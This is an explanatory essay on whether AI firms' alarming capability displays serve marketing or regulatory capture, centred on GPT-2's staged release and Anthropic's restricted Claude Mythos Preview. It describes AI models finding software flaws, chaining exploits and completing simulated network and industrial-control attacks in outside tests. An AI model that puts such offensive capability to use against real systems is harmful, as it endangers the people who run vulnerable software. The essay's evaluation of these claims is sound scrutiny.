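# Whether AI companies' displays of impressive model capabilities serve their commercial interests and push toward government regulation

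## The argument, the counterargument and the questions that decide between them

AI companies publish striking demonstrations of their newest models' abilities and occasionally withhold a model because they consider it too dangerous for general use. Critics regard these announcements as advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors, large businesses, armed forces and regulators that it is powerful. Others find this theory implausible because much of the public already dislikes AI and few people buy products that frighten them. The dispute dates back to at least 2019 and became much more intense in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and declined to sell it to the public.

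### The companies, their customers and their money

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI transparency, defines the term more precisely, by computing power. According to the National Law Review, the law covers anyone who has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

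Consumers use these companies' chatbots, free or by subscription. Businesses build the models into their own software or give them to their staff, and governments buy them for offices, intelligence agencies and armed forces. The mix of customers varies widely between companies, which matters because an announcement that puts off one group may attract another. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that the research firm Emarketer expected 36.6% of US internet users to use OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2026 and 27.4% to use Google's Gemini, but only 5.4% to use Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic can frighten many people without losing many sales, because more than 80% of its revenue comes from businesses. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its five largest customers alone supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

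Frontier developers also need outside money, because they have to commit to computing hardware years before customers pay for what runs on it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), listed "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" among the things his company does that look weird. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reported that a September draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing showed $518 billion of computing commitments, most of which the company could not cancel. A month later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. He counts $131 billion of cash in hand, out of $141 billion raised, but Anthropic can meet obligations of that size only if its revenue keeps multiplying or investors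 keep believing that it will, which makes investors an audience for every announcement it makes.

A capability display is a public announcement or demonstration that shows what a model can do. Some displays are impressive, such as a record test score or the solution to a previously unsolved problem, while others are alarming, such as a list of crimes the model could assist or a restricted release. In a restricted release, the company gives the model only to chosen organisations, usually citing safety as the reason. Companies freely mix the two kinds of display. Nolan noted that Anthropic's prospectus mentions both a coming "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society".

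### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented a table of benchmark records and samples of fluent prose, then described how malicious people might use such a system to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. Because of these risks, OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also urged governments to monitor AI more systematically, and said that it was hiring. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who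 co-wrote the piece, later helped to found Anthropic.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. It released a version about 8% of full size in February, one about a quarter of full size in May and one about half in August. It published the whole model with its code on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019). Between stages, outside researchers studied what the model could do. At Cornell, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2 news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out some of the better machine-written samples. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But by August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies, so withholding the original offered less and less protection. With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of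 misuse so far".

Some researchers had suspected a publicity stunt from the start. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI had given selected news outlets a demonstration version while withholding the full model. The episode "catapulted" the company into the public eye, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the magazine that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark countered that AI researchers would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them.

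In April 2026 Altman called the fear about GPT-2, in retrospect, "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, had already rejected a similar account from the company in 2025. He wrote that the release was itself iterative deployment and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. Altman's remark falls short of admitting that the alarm was hype, since people can worry sincerely and be wrong. Nine quiet months of gradual release are also only modest evidence about what a sudden release would have done.

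### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic's claim seven years later was far larger. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and with it the finding that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three:

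- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, which the model had chained together, gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

The maintainers had patched all three flaws by the time of the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Outsiders therefore had to take much of the claim on trust that day, and independent tests of the model's abilities came later.

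Anthropic gave access to the model only to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set up this programme, Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also published a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, abilities and risks.

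The restricted release was also a product launch. Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens for participants who used up their credits. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presented the model to Amazon's cloud customers as Anthropic's "most advanced AI model to date". Anthropic also disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. By October it had widened access into a three-tier programme that qualifying security professionals could apply to join.

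Reactions split at once. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign", a phrase the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted sceptically in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* The independent developer Simon Willison was more sober. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare.

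### How alarm could advertise

In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A critic takes a company's boast at face value, presents the promised wonder as a threat, and leaves readers more convinced of the boast. Vinsel was accusing academics and journalists. In 2024 he again criticised scholars, who he thought preferred newly hyped technologies to the ones already doing harm, as NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises. Critics of the AI industry go further and argue that a company can write criti-hype about itself.

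In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, as the journalist Casey Newton recalled in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The heads of three competing companies had publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction, and they continued to develop it.

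Brian Phillips, a writer at The Ringer, makes the commercial case most bluntly, in a May 2026 essay that Jim Naureckas of the media-watch group FAIR quoted at length. Phillips reasons that nobody pays a trillion dollars for a buggy gadget that makes life slightly easier, but people might pay that for something able to destroy humanity. He grants that such talk may make people hate the industry. That doesn't weaken his argument, which is that the talk attracts investors and that awe keeps everyone from asking how well the product works. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against credulous AI hype*, raises the narrower suspicion that by publishing claims about Mythos without releasing the model, Anthropic could build excitement before its stock-market listing for something not yet ready to ship.

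Competitors have joined in the criticism. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in an April 2026 memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", and Altman called the Mythos launch "fear-based marketing". The reasoning also extends to armies and intelligence agencies, for whom a model that breaks into computers is both a tool and a hazard. Anthropic linked Mythos to the need for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

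David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, is the main proponent of the political version of the charge. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the industry they govern rather than the public. The theory is that frightened legislators write demanding rules, which a large company can afford to comply with and a small rival cannot. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*,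 argued that dismissing safety talk as a commercial tactic was convenient for people who want AI built as fast as possible. Sacks is also a venture capitalist and Dresser sells a competing product, so neither is neutral, though that doesn't make either of them wrong.

### Why it might be terrible advertising

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026) that "Our product will make you economically useless, and possibly kill you" is no way to sell anything. He compares it to selling a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family, so that they can never work again, and carries a 2 to 25 percent chance of something worse. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, offers Smith some support in Platformer. He argues that the people building AI "co-created" the public's disdain for it by describing it for years as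 imminent and dangerous. By April 2026, after a man had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman was asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that withholding Mythos was costly for Anthropic, since a general release could have raised its yearly revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars. If so, the restriction was a costly signal, meaning one too expensive for an insincere company to send. *Against credulous AI hype* replies that Wiblin gives no source for his figure, and that the figure reads like marketing to investors.

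Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against Phillips's argument. If the company were using danger to attract investors, one would expect the prospectus to emphasize it, but Mowshowitz found Anthropic trying to sound normal and "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This evidence is limited because lawyers shape a prospectus more than publicists do.

Smith's salesman is standing at a household's front door, and Phillips's is in a room full of investors. Both writers could be right.

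### Five questions

Much of the quarrel comes from treating several claims as one. The magazine Entrepreneur, reporting on critics of the Mythos launch, explained "regulatory capture" as the use of safety warnings for marketing. But winning customers and bending the law are different achievements, and a company could manage one and fail at the other. The argument needs at least these questions answered separately:

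1. Is the capability real? Outside tests and independently confirmed results bear on this.
2. Does the display bring in buyers, and which ones? Contracts, revenue and buyers' own reasons for buying are the evidence, counted separately for consumers, businesses, governments and investors.
3. Does it move governments to regulate? Here one looks for officials who acted after a display and gave it as their reason.
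4. Would those rules favour the company? That depends on what the rules require, whom they exempt and what compliance costs a small firm compared with a large one.
5. Was any of this intended?

Showing that a company intended an effect takes different evidence from showing that the effect occurred. Testing for the effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the display. A contract signed a month after an alarming announcement proves little by itself, because the customer may simply have wanted a good model. Evidence of intention has to reveal what people inside the company believed and planned. It can come from private messages, testimony from former staff, what insiders said before they had anything to sell, and what they gave up. Altman wrote in 2015, years before ChatGPT, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's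 continued existence. That is some evidence of sincerity, though he may later have found the same words useful. Dresser's memo is the right kind of private document, but it shows how OpenAI wanted its staff to see Anthropic, and almost nothing about Anthropic's plans.

Evidence of commercial benefit and evidence of intent cannot substitute for each other. Companies could profit from alarm without having staged it, just as a glazier profits from a hailstorm. Smith's microwave example has the reverse limitation, because companies often run bad advertisements and a warning that repels customers may still have been intended as marketing. A company may also not have a single intention. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, and a researcher who believes a warning and a salesperson who sees a use for it can both approve the same announcement.

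A display of a model's capabilities can be accurate and still be an advertisement, just as a carmaker that publishes an honest crash-test score is still selling cars. The AWS notice about Mythos could be entirely accurate, and Amazon would still have posted it to win business. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was real, and attackers could have found it, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing it.

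## Checking whether the displayed capability is real

To judge whether a displayed capability is real, a reader should first find out exactly what the company measured, then what baseline it compared against, how often the model was wrong, which outsiders could repeat the work, and what the company withheld. Starting with what was measured helps because people often argue about whether a result is impressive before they have agreed on what it was. Claude Mythos Preview is a good worked example because many outsiders examined Anthropic's claims about it between April and November 2026.

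### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic claimed that Mythos was good at both finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between the two skills. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, does too, comparing finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and writing an exploit to making the pick that opens it. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender often needs only the first.

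Anthropic's own security researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describe their method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the model on an isolated machine with a program's source code and asked it, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once and pointed each at a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most promising. A final copy reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The results therefore reflect the search procedure and the budget as well as the model.

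Mythos also found many flaws that were far from being usable attacks. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and Mythos failed to write a working exploit for a flaw it had found in a program that separates cloud customers from one another.

The most quoted figure for exploits was 181, the number of working exploits Mythos wrote from flaws that the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in part of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the target was a test program imitating part of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox (the barrier that confines a malicious web page) or its other layers of defence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that this made the job much easier than a real attack. He was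 right about the 181 exploits, but Anthropic also reported a different browser exploit that did escape the sandbox. It published no details of that exploit that outsiders could examine, so this bigger claim remains untested.

### Compared with what

Anthropic mostly compared Mythos with its own earlier models. In one test, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos and Opus 4.6 once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got past the two mildest steps only once. Mythos reached the top step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Both models had the same targets and number of tries, so most of the difference probably comes from the models themselves.

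Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted in remarks to The Observer that Anthropic had offered no comparison between Mythos and existing automated security tools (AI Now Institute, *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*). This is a serious gap, because a company deciding whether to worry about Mythos or buy it already runs such tools and needs to know what the model would add.

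The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could make something like this comparison because they had already run several AI scanners on their code. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that the earlier tools had all led to more fixes than Mythos, which he considered natural because they had easier bugs to find. Going last put Mythos at a disadvantage, so the result shows that it had little left to find in curl, but is weak evidence of how it would have done had it gone first.

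Newport compared Mythos with Opus 4.6 and was unimpressed. Anthropic had said that the older model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old, so he thought the Mythos announcement repeated the same claim with a bigger number. The score on one security benchmark had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%, which he called solid incremental progress. But the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Epoch AI adds that several benchmarks used to compare models were already close to their maximum, where even a large difference in ability changes the score very little.

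The doubters' best-known evidence came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models he tried spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one small model worked out the whole problem and another declared the code robust. Fort, who is chief scientist of Aisle, which sells a competing system, concluded that the advantage lies more in the system around a model than in the model.

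Fort's experiment shows less than many readers took from it. He gave the models the relevant function and some context, so they didn't have to search for it, and he said plainly that he had not shown open models finding and exploiting the flaw unaided. A reader later gave one of the models the repaired code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated that check and published results for six models, with three runs each. Only one model was right every time, and three wrongly flagged the repaired code in every run. Models that flag all code as vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the first test.

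Much of the apparent agreement among several experts also came from this one experiment. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Marcus, Newport and the security expert Bruce Schneier all drew on it. A commenter on the post observed that Newport listed it twice, once under Fort's name and once as a finding by the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who had been quoting Fort.

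David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a harder version. They gave three models the whole file containing each of six flaws linked to Mythos, without saying what was wrong, and allowed three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. (The paper labels the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to the older Opus 4.) Kimi K2 had caught the FreeBSD flaw when Fort handed it the function, but missed it in all three attempts here. Search is evidently a large part of the difficulty, even within a file or two. The result weakens the claim that any cheap model could have done what Mythos did. It doesn't show how far ahead Mythos was, because David and Gervais did not test Mythos and allowed only minutes per attempt, whereas Anthropic had paid for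 up to a thousand runs.

Better search systems narrow the gap between Mythos and other models. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a system running on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro that found a flaw in a cryptography library that Mythos had reported earlier. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39, but this was a single flaw, and the researchers already knew there was one to find. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security expert Phil Venables said that companies without access to Mythos had used ordinary models to examine their own code and found plenty to be frightened of. Anthropic likewise wrote in its May update on Project Glasswing that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

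### How often the model was wrong

Khlaaf also objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate, which is how often a tool flags sound code. Schneier and David Lie made the same complaint in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, writing that the public had seen "a highlight reel" and couldn't tell whether it was representative.

A model that catches every flaw in a program can still be nearly useless if it also flags too much sound code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that leading models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of sound code samples in one test. At the 15% rate, a model that caught all 100 flawed functions in a hypothetical program of 100,000 would also raise 14,985 false alarms, and a human reviewer would find one real flaw in about every 150 reports.

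In April Anthropic reported that contractors who read 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But the model had already discarded its weaker reports, and agreement about severity is poor evidence of how many of its original alarms were false.

By May, outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic itself had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, later compared the model's ratings with the software maintainers' ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Where both ratings existed, the model had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their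 own work, but they also know best which parts of it an attacker can reach.

So the model is good at telling whether a flaw exists but tends to overstate how severe it is. This matters because the launch headline was "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in open-source software. If they confirmed the same share of all 6,202 that Mythos had rated high or critical, the total would be nearly 3,900. "Thousands" was therefore a reasonable projection, though reviewers had confirmed far fewer at launch.

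Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% valid. This is impressive, with some qualifications:

- The figures cover all of Anthropic's models, so they don't isolate Mythos.
- Reviewers had looked at only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious, so the rest may be worse.
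- "Valid" includes flaws that someone else had already reported and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix.
- Maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic regards patches as the more reliable measure, though a slow one.

Garrity also found a discrepancy in the records about five months after the launch. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the underlying ledger showed 202 and contained more withdrawn entries than fixed ones. He suspected poor record-keeping, but still thought such tools were incredibly valuable for finding flaws.

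By Garrity's account, Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers accepted one, dismissed three as false alarms and classed the last as an ordinary bug. Stenberg still praised the report as a whole for containing "barely any false positives", because it also gave good descriptions of about twenty lesser bugs. The false-positive rate therefore depends on whether it covers only the claimed vulnerabilities or all the reported bugs.

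The type of flaw also matters, and Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm those automatically. Schneier and Lie expected the model to do worse on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and industrial controls, so a low error rate on well-known open-source code may not carry over to those systems.

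Khlaaf's objection was therefore correct when she made it. Anthropic has since answered part of it, but still has not published the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output or a side-by-side test against conventional tools.

### Tests outside the company

The strongest evidence comes from people who ran the model themselves, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did within days of the launch. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest tier of AISI's isolated hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for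 Opus 4.6.

AISI noted that the simulated network had no defenders watching it and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon seemed to have caught up. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos on AISI's expert puzzles, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI found that the two models had looked equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was about level with GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had given its partners a stronger one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in AISI's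 later tests, Mythos finished the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The stronger version of Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Seven months is a big jump in a fast-moving field, but 3 months, the lower end of the interval for Mythos, would be fairly ordinary.

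This index is less independent of Anthropic than it may look. Epoch attributes much of the jump to four sets of tests. AISI ran one, and Anthropic developed another, which simulates cryptocurrency thefts. The other two are new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic ran Mythos on both, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. On ExploitBench, Mythos turned 21 of 41 known browser flaws into complete exploits, and no other model managed one with the standard setup. Anthropic gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, who verified the results. On ExploitGym, Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, against 15 for Opus 4.6, with some security protections turned off. Outside verification of a company's transcripts is good evidence that the successes are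 genuine, but it is weaker than an outside run because the company still controls the setup.

Epoch could not tell how much of the recent rise in flaws found was due to a better model and how much to greater spending. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Anthropic's free credits had probably also paid for a much larger search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. A fair test would give both models the same code and the same budget. Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart. It concluded that the advance in writing exploits was large but the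 advance in finding flaws was unclear, and that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. Its rankings may be better than those of earlier models but still overstate how serious flaws are, as the maintainers' ratings suggest.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. His denial is too strong given the evidence Epoch collected, because nobody has shown or ruled out a large advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget.

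### What Anthropic withheld

At launch, Anthropic withheld the model from the public, along with the details of more than 99% of the flaws, which nobody had yet patched. Publishing those details would have helped attackers, and security researchers normally give maintainers about 90 days before they publish. But the secrecy also benefited Anthropic by making its claims harder to check. Khlaaf argued that refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate" those claims. Since the secrecy both protected against attackers and benefited the company, we can't infer Anthropic's motive from the secrecy alone.

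Readers can check whether the secrecy has an end date. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of its unreleased findings and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the files "could be empty". The hashes are valuable because Anthropic promised to open the files, and a company that was bluffing would have little reason to set a date for its own exposure. By November Anthropic had listed 7,349 such commitments, and the public vulnerability registers contained dozens of its findings, including flaws in Linux, LibreOffice and OpenSSL.

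Withholding the model created a problem that is harder to solve, because outsiders had to rely on whoever Anthropic chose to give access. AISI is a good choice because it is a government body with its own tests. The launch partners are a weaker choice, since they received free credits and many of them sell or use Anthropic's models.

### Proofs, an enzyme and a secret

Displays in mathematics, biology and cryptography from the autumn of 2026 show how much depends on the kind of check available.

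On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems have no practical method for finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. Six papers followed on 4 December, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) and *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026), the main result in both cases has been formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anyone can rerun the check without having to trust OpenAI. A human still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the announced theorem, but this is far less work than checking the proof.

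Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but mathematicians have to judge whether it is interesting and whether the method is new. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A verified proof also doesn't show how many other problems the model failed on, how much the attempts cost, or how much people helped. Schneier's remark about the highlight reel therefore applies here too, even though every result shown is real.

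Anthropic's biology display in September was harder to check. The company said that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (*The New York Times*, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said it did not train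 Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

The complaint supports part of the display, because Claude's result is less likely to be a mistake if the Copenhagen team had already found the same system. But it casts doubt on the claims that the discovery was new and that Claude made it largely alone. Biologists can look for the enzyme in the same databases and test it in a laboratory, but no laboratory test can show who thought of it first or how much guidance the model had. To answer those questions, an independent reviewer would need to read the complete logs of the search and the instructions people gave.

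Outsiders can check almost nothing in the cryptography case. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and gives no methods. It also says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

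That confirmation is good evidence because the agency has expert cryptographers and does not sell AI models. But it doesn't let us test the claim ourselves, so we have to rely on the agency's competence and candour, and on what it saw. The involvement of two rival companies helps a little, since each would normally be glad to expose the other's exaggeration, though less so in a joint announcement. The confirmation also leaves open how severe the weaknesses are, how much of the work the models did, and whether the companies' next models will do anything similar.

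### Two mistakes to avoid

A claim isn't necessarily false because the company would profit from exaggerating it. Newport concluded that we should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until somebody independent has verified them. Waiting for verification is sensible, but he also suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. AISI's simulations and the exploit benchmarks later provided evidence against this.

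Probability theory makes the error easy to see. An announcement should change the odds that a claim is true by this ratio:

(chance of the announcement if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of the announcement if the claim is false)

If a company would be equally likely to make an announcement whether its claim was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the announcement should not change a reader's belief in the claim. The announcement would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to make it when the claim was false. A motive to exaggerate moves the ratio closer to 1 but gives no reason to think it is below 1. The ratio stays higher when outsiders will soon be able to check the claim, because bluffing is then riskier for the company. The same reasoning applies to the critics. Fort and Garrity both work for companies with something to sell, but their data are still worth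 reading.

The second, opposite mistake is to accept the story that came with a claim because the claim is true. Mythos could write exploits that earlier models could not, but this doesn't show that it was unique. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of trend, and Anthropic's own researchers, Cheng and colleagues, expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued as early as June that freely available models had closed the gap. That was probably premature for exploits, since few models could write them in May, but a lead of a few months doesn't amount to a monopoly.

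The capability alone also does not show how dangerous a general release would have been. That depends on how well real targets defend themselves, which AISI did not test, on how quickly people install patches, and on what safeguards the public version would have had. Epoch AI thought wide availability would probably force defenders to patch much faster or face many more successful attacks. This is a forecast by informed people, and it rests only partly on the benchmark scores.

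A capability can also be more dangerous when more models have it. Marcus offered the abilities of open-weight models as a reason not to panic about Mythos. But if cheap models that anyone can download could do most of what Mythos does, people who run vulnerable software would have been in more danger, even though Anthropic would have had less to boast about.

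## Tracing the effect on military and government customers

Governments buy powerful models partly because the models work, so proof that Mythos can write exploits doesn't show that announcing this ability won Anthropic any government business. Critics make the more specific claim that displays, especially alarming ones, win over armies and intelligence agencies that would otherwise have bought less, later or from someone else.

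### How a display could win a state customer

Suppose a company announces that its new model can break into almost any computer. Defence officials learn that such a tool is possible, assume that a hostile state will have one before long, and want their own by then. Few people outside the company understand the model, so the officials ask the company selling it how worried they should be and what they need.

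If displays of a model's capabilities lead to government sales, governments would buy soon after a display, and from the company that made it rather than from any company with a good model. Officials would cite the display, or the danger it revealed, as their reason, and contracts would cover the company's advice about future dangers as well as its software. Timing is the weakest evidence, since almost any contract follows some announcement. Officials' stated reasons are better evidence, though officials have their own motives for what they tell reporters. Contract text is hard to fake, but it seldom includes the reasons for the purchase.

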